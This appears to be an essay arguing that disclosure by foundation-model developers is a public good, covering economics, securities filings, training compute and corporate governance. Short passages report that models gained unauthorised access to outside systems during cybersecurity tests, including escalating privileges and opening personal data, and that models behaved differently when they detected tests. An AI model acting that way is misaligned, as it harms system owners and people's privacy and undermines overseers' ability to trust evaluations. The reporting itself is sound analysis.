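# Corporate transparency as a public good: the case for disclosure by companies that build foundation models

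## Companies that build foundation models and what they publish

Corporate transparency in artificial intelligence is the extent to which outsiders can obtain the information they need about the companies that build foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These companies, known as developers, decide what goes into a model, how to test it and when to release it, and they publish only some of what they know about those decisions. Researchers, investors, governments and the developers themselves disagree about how much more developers should publish and what good it would do.

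### From data to use

Work on a model begins with data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a scorecard for developers, lists the ways a company can get it. The company can download public datasets, copy web pages with programs called crawlers, reuse its own customers' conversations, buy licences from publishers and online platforms, pay people to write new examples, or have other models generate them. Engineers then filter the material and decide how much of each language and subject to keep.

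Training takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with no useful values. A program has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training on worked examples and graded answers turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. "Upstream" refers to everything that goes into building the model: the data and the people who produced or labelled it, the chips, electricity and water, the code, the training methods and the money.

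Next the developer tests the model. Some tests measure capabilities, such as programming skill, and others look for risks, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. If a test finds a problem, the developer can train the model further or add filters around it. Some developers also let outside evaluators try the model before release. The developer then decides whether to keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or to release open weights, which anyone can download. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released open weights for the models that Wan and colleagues scored. The model's design, test results, safeguards and release terms form the middle group of facts, which the Index calls "model".

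"Downstream" covers what happens once people use the model. A bank might build a customer-service agent on it, a ministry might sign a contract to use it, a student might ask it for help with an essay, and someone else might try to write malware with it. Outsiders want to know how many people use the model and for what, which uses the developer forbids, what goes wrong, and who gains or loses.

Information about one stage of a model's development can change how we interpret information about another. If the training data contained the questions from a well-known programming test, a high score on that test would reflect memory as well as skill. A firm that bought the model for its score would then have a less capable model than it expected. Wan and colleagues found that no developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

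### The developers and the people their decisions reach

Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns developers' technical documents into trading cards. Its 28 cards cover nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Thinking Machines, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the cards. Wan and colleagues also scored Alibaba, Amazon, IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and the image company Midjourney.

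The largest of these companies have grown very quickly. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures reported in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Microsoft's was $3.8 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI, which is not publicly traded, at $730 billion in February, excluding $110 billion in new investment, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In the same announcement,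 OpenAI said it had more than nine million paying business users and that governments were building services on its platform.

Foundation models affect many people who never chose a developer, such as a writer whose web pages a crawler copied, a household that shares a power grid with a data centre, or a patient whose clinic has started to draft its letters with a model. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, describes a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam, that identifies who bore the cost of each. One entry concerns a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Chakravorti writes that the people in the register bore AI's costs "mostly without consent or return".

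Savers have a stake too, often through a pension fund they do not manage. In October 2026, AI stocks fell after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI had no listed shares, so the losses fell on the owners of other companies, who had been relying on a revenue figure they could not check.

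### What an outsider can read

Companies that build foundation models write nearly all of the documents about themselves. They usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with a new model to describe its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. These cards can be long. Free Systems puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. But a card's length is a poor guide to how much a reader can check. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers reported a wide range of tests but often said too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Most companies disclosed very little about training data and computing power.

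A safety framework applies to a developer's models in general. It names the severe risks that the company tests for, sets thresholds, and states what the company will do if a model reaches one, such as delaying release until its security improves. The framework is a promise about future conduct, so readers need a risk report for evidence of whether the company kept it. In a risk report, the developer uses test results and monitoring to argue how likely its current models are to cause severe harm. The company's own staff write both documents. Outsiders usually see the report's conclusions and selected evidence, but not the full results and logs.

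Usage policies list what customers may and may not do with a model. The rules tend to be clear, but the policies usually include little about how the company detects violations or how many accounts it suspends. In 2024, several developers explained for the first time how they enforce their policies, in reports they prepared for that year's edition of the Index.

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, such as a security breach or a customer's misuse of a model. The developer can report only what it noticed, and unless a law requires more, it decides which events to reveal. Some disclosures appear where few people would look. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.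 In one case the model found a password, used it to gain an administrator's powers, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had itself found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

In 2010, Google published a transparency report that counted government demands to remove content or hand over information, more than 1,200 of them from 36 jurisdictions. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published similar reports. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers adopt the practice and regularly publish a structured account of how they build and release their models. It also described weaknesses in social media companies' reports. Each platform chose what to include, so it could favor topics that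 made it look good. Many did not explain how they calculated their figures, though a user count, for example, depends on how a company treats one person with several accounts. Platforms also rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted someone other than the company to decide what the reports must cover, with the same items for every developer.

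The developer named on a transparency report may not have written it. Stanford CRFM (2025), the university research centre that hosts the Index, lists 13 reports for the 2025 edition. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and IBM, submitted their own. The Index team had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from information it gathered itself.

Securities filings are different because the law dictates much of their content and lets buyers of the shares sue over false or misleading statements. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The company writes it with its lawyers and bankers, and the SEC reviews it but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has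 the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft confidentially, and the public version followed on October 26, which was 24 days before trading began.

The filing is about 240,000 words long, and some 30 per cent of it covers risks. Mills called it an unusually candid warning, since no earlier company had told investors that its technology might threaten humanity. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' share offerings, while Mowshowitz was judging it against the size of the danger.

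Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic's securities filing for presenting job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as risks to the company while leaving out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. Some of Chakravorti's examples fit poorly. One is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged before Anthropic had any products, so no prospectus for Claude would have covered the case. The broader point holds, because a securities filing is meant to inform people deciding whether to buy shares.

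Even so, it gives the public information that it would not otherwise have. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, used the company's disclosures to report that Anthropic had committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, and that it was unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz called the company profitable, arguing that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion and that an $80 billion loss on paper came from revaluing notes as the company's own value rose. Readers can debate Anthropic's profitability because both sets of figures are public. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027 and has published no such filing. It prefers to cite annualised revenue, which, as Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*,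 combines money from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. A newspaper reported the latest figure, $50 billion at the end of November, citing unnamed sources.

### Who needs the information

The people who read these documents want different things from them, and an answer that satisfies one reader can be useless to another.

| Reader | A question that reader needs answered | Where the answer might be |
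|---|---|---|
| Investors | How much money has the company taken in, as opposed to what it projects? | A securities filing, if the company has made one |
| Business customers | How much notice will we get before the developer changes or withdraws the model we built on? | The developer's policy on versions, and its log of changes |
| Users | Does the company train on my conversations, and how long does it keep them? | The privacy terms |
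| Researchers | Can we rerun the developer's risk tests and get the same results? | The system card, if the code and prompts come with it |
| Journalists | Which governments have bought the model, and for what work? | Seldom a company document; more often public contracts or leaks |
| Regulators | When a model reached a risk threshold, did the company do what it had promised? | The safety framework, read beside the risk report |

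People who never chose a developer's products rarely read what the company publishes. They depend on researchers, journalists and regulators to ask for information on their behalf, but of all the readers of these disclosures, those groups have the least bargaining power. A large customer can make disclosure a condition of its contract, and an investor can withhold money.

### The claim and three positions on it

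Near the start of their paper, Wan and colleagues make their central claim that transparency about the practices of foundation model companies is "an essential public good" because these companies play a key role in shaping the future. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Wan and colleagues write that transparency is "necessary to ensure corporate governance, mitigate societal harms from AI, and promote competition". In that passage, they don't argue for these three reasons before moving on to the problem of measurement. They also leave open how much else, besides transparency, these goals would require.

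Supporters of disclosure hold that developers should publish much more than they do, because so many people now depend on the same few companies. Defenders of confidentiality reply that some of this information would help rivals copy a model or help criminals and hostile states misuse it, so a developer should keep it private or share it only with selected recipients. Others doubt that publication achieves much unless someone outside the company can check the information and has the power to act on the findings. These positions overlap. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, want a standard report from every developer but call transparency "merely a mechanism" for pursuing other goals.

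## Why information about these companies is called a public good

Wan and colleagues call transparency "an essential public good", which could mean two things. In everyday speech, a public good is anything that benefits the public. Economists use the term more narrowly, for goods that are easy to share and hard to withhold, and a standard argument in economics is that markets supply too little of them. If this argument applies to developers, they will publish less information than would be best for society, even if every one of them is honest and well run.

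### The economic definition

Paul Samuelson gave the concept of a public good its modern form in 1954, in a paper two and a half pages long (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). The paper contrasted private goods with "collective consumption goods". Only one person can eat a given piece of bread, but a lighthouse's light is just as useful to the next ship after one has steered by it. Economists now call this property of the light non-rivalry. In 1955, Samuelson traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

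Non-rivalry changes how much of a good society should produce. A baker should make another loaf if one customer values it at more than it costs. With a collective good, everyone uses the same unit, so their benefits add up. Samuelson's condition for the efficient quantity is ΣMRS = MRT, where ΣMRS is the total that all users would give up for one more unit and MRT is what society must give up to produce it. A lighthouse that costs 100 is worth building if 200 shipowners value it at 1 each, though no owner would pay for it alone.

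Textbooks add a second property, non-excludability, which means nobody can practically stop non-payers from using the good. Samuelson's definition did not include it. Richard Musgrave did most to join the two properties in the 1960s. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* describes the resulting ideal as a good that is equally available to everyone in a community and costs nothing extra when more people use it. Buchanan called this definition "highly restrictive", and most real goods don't meet it, such as a city park that is open to all but can get crowded.

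Published information about a developer is almost perfectly non-rival. A journalist can still use a system card after a pension fund has read it, and another download costs next to nothing. A hospital that checks a model's error rate loses nothing when other hospitals check it too. Traders are a partial exception, because the first to learn that a company's revenue is weak can sell before the price falls, while the hundredth gains nothing.

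Facts in a company's files become a public good in the full sense only when the company publishes them, because until then it can easily exclude readers. After publication, exclusion is close to impossible, since copyright protects the wording of a document and not the facts in it. The evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company let it see internal evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the group had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evidence was non-rival, since METR's reading it took nothing away from Anthropic, but Anthropic could still keep it from everyone else.

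### Why importance is not enough

Wan and colleagues introduce the phrase "public good" by pointing to the companies' role in shaping the future. That role is a reason to think information about the companies is valuable, which makes it a public good in the everyday sense, but it doesn't show that companies will publish too little of it. Food is more essential than any system card, and shops sell it without being legally required to. A fireworks display is a public good in the economic sense, even though it is trivial, because anyone nearby can watch it.

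Their conclusions depend on the economic sense of "public good". They do not expect current market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque topics, and they say this warrants considering whether policymakers should intervene. To explain why the market won't supply information that matters, they need a reason why the people who benefit from it cannot get the company to publish it. The economic theory of public goods offers such a reason, though they don't spell it out.

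The Index team also treats transparency as an instrumental good, meaning one that people want for its effects. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition, calls it "an essential precondition" for public accountability, scientific innovation and effective governance. An instrumental good can also be a public good in the economic sense. A lighthouse is one example, since people want its light because it guides ships. But a disclosure is then worth only as much as what its readers can do with it, so supporters have to make the case for each kind of information separately.

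### How a useful disclosure stays private

As a hypothetical example, suppose that publishing some fact would cost a developer $10,000 and earn it $5,000, perhaps by winning over a few cautious customers. Publication would also be worth $1,000 to each of 40 outsiders, including researchers, local officials and other companies' customers.

Publishing the fact would cost the developer 10 and bring it 5, leaving it 5 worse off, so it keeps the fact private. Society as a whole would gain 5 + 40 − 10 = 35 from publication. The developer's result differs from society's because the developer bears the cost but receives none of the outsiders' 40.

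In principle, the outsiders could cover the developer's shortfall of 5 themselves. Each of the 40 would need to pay only 0.125 for something worth 1. But once the developer publishes the fact, people who paid nothing can read it too, so each outsider does better by letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. The outsiders would also have to find one another and agree on shares, and each would have a reason to understate what the fact was worth. Samuelson saw the same difficulty with taxes. If people's tax bills depend on how much they say they want a public good, they will understate how much they want it.

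Changing the numbers can change the answer.

| Situation | Cost to developer | Return to developer | Worth to outsiders | Does the developer publish? | Effect on society of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 40 | No | +35 |
| Customers reward openness | 10 | 12 | 40 | Yes | +42 |
| Only four outsiders can use the fact | 10 | 5 | 4 | No | −1 |
| The fact reveals a valuable method | 60 | 5 | 40 | No | −15 |
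| An attacker uses the fact to do 50 of harm | 10 | 5 | −10 | No | −15 |
| The same attack, but publishing wins prestige | 10 | 12 | −10 | Yes | −8 |

If customers reward openness enough, the developer will publish without a legal requirement. If few people can use the information, or if publishing it would expose a valuable secret or help an attacker, the developer is right to withhold it. In the bottom row, a company discloses too much. It publishes something harmful because it ignores outsiders' losses, just as it ignored their gains. Markets undersupply a disclosure only when its cost exceeds the company's own return but is less than the total benefit to everyone, so the argument doesn't imply that developers should publish everything.

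Part of the developer's cost may be a transfer to rivals rather than a loss to society. Suppose that 2 of the 10 is staff time and 8 is profit that would move to rivals once they read the disclosure. The developer loses all 10, but society loses only the 2. If the rivals' gain is not already part of the outsiders' 40, publishing now adds 43 instead of 35. This makes withholding look worse, but companies might no longer pay for research if the profits went to rivals, which is the usual defence of trade secrets.

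A few parties can sometimes solve the problem by trading. If a single bank valued the fact at 6, it could cover the missing 5. Developers can also trade disclosures with each other. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The next month, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), "responding in kind" to data that labs rarely share. In the starting case, if each company's disclosure is worth 6 to the other, each gains 5 + 6 − 10 = 1. The wider public also got to see both curves, but only because the two companies had something to offer each other, whereas the 40 outsiders have nothing to trade.

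### The argument over securities disclosure

The American rules on securities filings date from the 1930s. By the 1960s some economists doubted that the rules had helped investors. In 1984 the *Virginia Law Review* published two papers on whether the public-good argument could justify the rules.

John Coffee's *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984) focuses on the analysts who study companies. An analyst who discovers that a firm is in trouble can sell the finding to clients, but the clients trade on it and pass it on, and soon everyone can infer it from the share price. Because the analyst captures only part of the value, the market pays for too little research. Several analysts may also each spend money finding the same fact to trade on it first. Much of that spending is wasted from society's point of view, because one trader's gain from being early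 is another's loss. Coffee argued that mandatory disclosure works as a subsidy to research. The company already has the facts and can publish them once for everyone, which leaves analysts more time to check and interpret them.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), agreed that information has features of a public good but thought this was a weaker argument for mandatory disclosure than its supporters believed. A company that discloses can raise its own share price, so it has some reason to publish even when no law requires it. They saw a better argument in the benefits to third parties. If an oil company reports its drilling costs, for example, investors can use the figures to judge every other oil company. Competitors can use them too, which gives the company a reason not to publish. The company also bears the whole cost of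 disclosure and cannot charge other firms' investors for the benefit.

Even so, Easterbrook and Fischel doubted that a mandate would do better than the market. Regulators may require the wrong information because they don't know which facts are worth the cost of disclosing, and established firms, lawyers and accountants can profit from elaborate rules that small companies struggle to afford. The two also thought that studies at the time had not settled whether federal disclosure rules left investors better off.

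Both sides' arguments are stronger for foundation models than they were for shares. Investors can pay less for the shares of a company that hides its finances, but a writer whose pages a crawler copied, or a household near a data centre, has no similar way to penalise a developer for secrecy. More of the benefit of disclosure therefore goes to third parties and less to the developer. However, accountants in 1984 had long-established ways to measure revenue, while AI researchers are still working out how to measure some of the most important risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A regulator who required a number for that today could get a precise figure that measures the wrong thing.

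Easterbrook and Fischel also saw a benefit in common formats. A figure is more useful when readers can compare it with other companies' figures calculated the same way. If all 13 companies in the 2025 Index reported a figure by the same method, readers could make 78 pairwise comparisons, but the first company to adopt the method would make none of them possible and the second would add only one. No company can create a common format alone, and each might prefer a definition that makes its own products look good. Someone has to choose one definition for all of them, but an industry body or a research group could do this as well as a government.

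### What training compute would tell outsiders

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written for the research website Our World in Data, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) ask AI companies to publish how much computation they use to train their models, and say that companies should be required to do so. Computation, or "compute", here means the number of calculations a computer performs during training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

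They want the figure because it would help explain why AI has improved so quickly. Developers have used far more compute and found better ways to design and train models, which the three authors call "know-how". Adding compute requires advanced chips, which come from very few factories, and data centres and power plants that can take years to build. Governments can also restrict chip exports, and communities can oppose construction. If most of the progress has come from compute, these limits could slow it down. Know-how doesn't depend on factories or power lines in the same way, so if it accounts for most of the progress, capabilities could keep jumping and governments would have little time to react.

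The paper compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when better machines allowed much more growth than having more people work longer hours, which had an obvious limit. The division is less clear in AI because researchers test new ideas with experiments, which also use chips. A shortage of compute could therefore slow the growth of know-how.

Outsiders currently have to estimate how much compute companies use to train their models. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because researchers cannot produce even a rough figure for them. No company has directly reported training compute for any of the leading models on a separate timeline, and almost all of those from the past year have no estimate either.

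The estimates that do exist come from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its method, gives two main ways to calculate a figure that a company has not reported. One is to count operations. For a common kind of language model the formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training examples × number of passes through the data

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula can't be used when a company discloses neither the size of the model nor the amount of data.

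The other way to estimate training compute starts with the hardware. OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work one V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. At full speed that chip performs 125 trillion operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent. Multiplying the chip-days by 86,400 seconds, the chip's top speed and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Because OpenAI had disclosed the chip-days, an error in the assumed speed would change the estimate only modestly. If the chips had run at 50 per cent, the total would be 1.35 × 10²².

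Outside estimates become less accurate when companies disclose less. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence levels and expects 90 per cent of those at each level to be within a given factor of the true value: 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

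An error of that size can prevent Ritchie and the others from answering their question. If a new model performs as well as an older design would have with 100 times the compute, and the company really used 10 times as much, better methods account for the other factor of 10. But if that 10 is a speculative estimate, the true multiple could be anything from about 0.3 to 310. The company could have used less compute and improved its methods 310-fold, or used 310 times the compute with worse methods.

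When a model has almost no published details, Epoch AI falls back on inferring its compute from test scores. This requires assuming how efficiently the developer turned compute into performance, which is what outsiders are trying to learn. Epoch AI says anyone studying how compute relates to test scores should exclude these estimates.

Publishing training compute would take very little work. Ritchie says that companies already have to know the figure for regulators and could release it by the end of the day. Wan and colleagues note that several companies disclosed it for the first time in 2024. One was AI21 Labs, which reported 6 × 10²³ operations along with its energy use and carbon emissions. A year later it no longer disclosed any of the three. A company that withholds the figure presumably has a reason other than the work involved, such as not wanting to show rivals how efficient its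 methods are. That concern deserves more weight than Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler give it when they write that there is "no good reason" to withhold the figure.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Readers found a use for this partial disclosure within a day or so. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took it as bad news for proposed treaties that would monitor only the largest computing clusters, since smaller ones might be enough to build a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, which a figure for each model would have settled.

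The companies would also need to count operations the same way. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, predicted that they would use different methods and that the totals would not be comparable. This worry is reasonable, because counting rules already vary. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, while some sources count it as one, and it records fine-tuning separately from the main total. A company that counted differently could halve its figure without lying. A written definition would solve most of this problem, and Epoch AI's existing rules could serve as a first draft.

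Others want to know how companies use their compute, beyond the total for each finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing three measures with the public, one of which is how compute is allocated. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. These reports would cover the experiments behind new know-how, which a figure for training a finished model can miss. But setting up this system would take much longer than publishing a number that companies already have.

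### Selling information or sharing it with a few

If a company can keep unpublished facts from outsiders, it can also charge for them. In the starting case, a developer that sold its fact to all 40 outsiders for just under 1 each would collect almost 40, more than its cost. Firms sell market research and credit ratings this way, so markets can sometimes supply such information.

Selling information works less well when the facts are about the seller. Buyers can pass the facts on. They also can't tell what a fact is worth until they know it, and by then they have no reason to pay, a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Any price also shuts out people whom the company could have informed at no extra cost. If another 100 people would each get 0.2 units of benefit from a fact, a price near 1 would exclude them all, and 20 units of benefit would be lost. A patient, or a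 writer whose work was crawled, is more likely to be among those 100 people than among the paying customers.

A company can instead share information only with a chosen group. Economists call such information a club good, because members can use it without depleting it and outsiders can't use it at all. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for example, all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. A warning about a new kind of attack could provide most of its benefit within such a group, and publishing it more widely might tip off attackers, so information like this is better shared as a club good.

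Private auditing works less well for evidence about how dangerous a model is. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, and it had negotiated the right to say whether they depended on evidence the company had redacted. Readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop from "opaque judgment", because the science is so young that researchers haven't agreed on what an auditor should check. They need to see the evidence and argue about it in the open. A regulator can learn from a private audit what one group of experts thinks, but the audit does little to help other experts improve the method.

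The other objection is that information has no value unless someone can use it. In the table, reducing the number of capable readers from 40 to four turned a gain of 35 into a loss of 1. Few savers or patients could use a count of floating-point operations, but they don't all need to, because one skilled reader can serve millions. Training compute figures already have skilled readers, since Epoch AI keeps a database of them and Our World in Data charts them. Other disclosures lack such readers. A specialist might need months to analyse a list of everything in a training dataset before a copyright holder could learn anything from it. The specialist's published findings would also be a public good, and it would be just as difficult to find someone to pay for them.

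## The case from corporate governance

Corporate governance is the arrangements by which directors, shareholders, employees and public authorities check the people who run a company. Each of these groups has some power over the company, so they can act on what they learn about it. Corporate governance is the first of the three goals for which Wan and colleagues consider transparency necessary.

Corporate governance depends on disclosure because managers know much more about a company than the people who oversee them. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Thousands of scattered shareholders owned the large American companies, but control had passed to managers who often held few of the shares. Congress passed the main securities laws in the next two years, and their chief remedy was to require companies to publish information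 about themselves.

### From a fact to a decision

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until it passes a security test, and the model fails a week before launch. For the promise to matter, someone outside management has to learn the result, compare it with the promise, and be able to insist on a delay. Directors can delay the launch, but they have no reason to if they hear only that testing is complete. Disclosure can also work without an order from the board, because managers who know that the board will see every result may postpone the launch themselves.

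| Who checks | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Test results and staff objections, before managers filter them | Delay a release or replace the chief executive |
| Shareholders | Revenue, costs, future commitments and who controls the votes | Sell, vote, or sue over false statements |
| Employees | What the company has promised, and whom they can safely tell if it breaks the promise | Object, resign or report |
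| Public authorities | Evidence that the company broke a law or departed from its charter | Investigate, fine, or ask a court for an order |

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, then a director, said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors told the public almost nothing about their reasons at the time. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. On Toner's account, management had not given the board the facts it needed, and the board then withheld the information that employees and investors needed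 to support its decision.

### Companies with a public purpose

Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes a July 2026 Delaware court ruling that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, must instead balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The directors would have had to accept an offer so far above the company's value even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit corporation's board could have weighed other factors.

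Delaware law gives the public no way to enforce this balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. But it can choose its own standards, and unless its charter says otherwise, it does not have to publish the report or have anyone verify it. Chakravorti writes that Anthropic's disclosures on this point describe effort rather than results.

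A company can also give up its public-benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had done so more than a year earlier without announcing it. In the meantime, people could have relied on a legal duty to the public that xAI no longer had.

According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 per cent, however many shares they own. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with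 fewer than three founders remaining.

These rules determine who can use disclosed information to change how the company is run. A saver who reads an alarming risk report can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders, while a trustee who reads it can help replace directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, even well-informed trustees keep their power only while founders and employees accept how the trustees use it.

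At OpenAI, public authorities have a larger role. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation that appoints its directors, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the conditions Delaware's attorney general announced for not objecting, directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release. An attorney general can enforce these conditions on the public's behalf without owning shares, but must first find out what the committee learned and what the company did about it.

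### Safety commitments and who can enforce them

The people who would benefit from a safety framework usually have no contract with the company that wrote it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who could force a developer to delay a release and miss its revenue target. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already pose.

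To check whether Anthropic followed that rule, an outsider would need to know what argument the company relied on and who approved it. Few outsiders could act on what they learned. Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have together held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. If only half of Anthropic's shares counted toward that voting power, the required stake would have been worth almost $90 billion at the end of the first day's trading.

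Sharma proposes that companies say in advance who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Directors could then compare the record with the rule instead of relying on a manager's recollection.

### What employees can report

Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. Managers often hide failures, and in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems well before anyone else. Anthropic tells investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. It also warns that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

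Equity Funding was an American financial company that invented insurance policies and sold them to other insurers. Ronald Secrist, a former officer, exposed the fraud by telling a stock analyst, Raymond Dirks, who investigated it. According to Secrist, other employees had taken similar charges to regulators, who did nothing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the cases exposed by someone outside management, employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The sample cannot include frauds that nobody discovered, but it suggests that employees are at least as important a check as auditors and the SEC.

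Employees may know things that no outsider would think to ask about, but they can lose their jobs and their shares for speaking up. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. California has since required the largest developers to give employees an anonymous way to tell the company about serious dangers.

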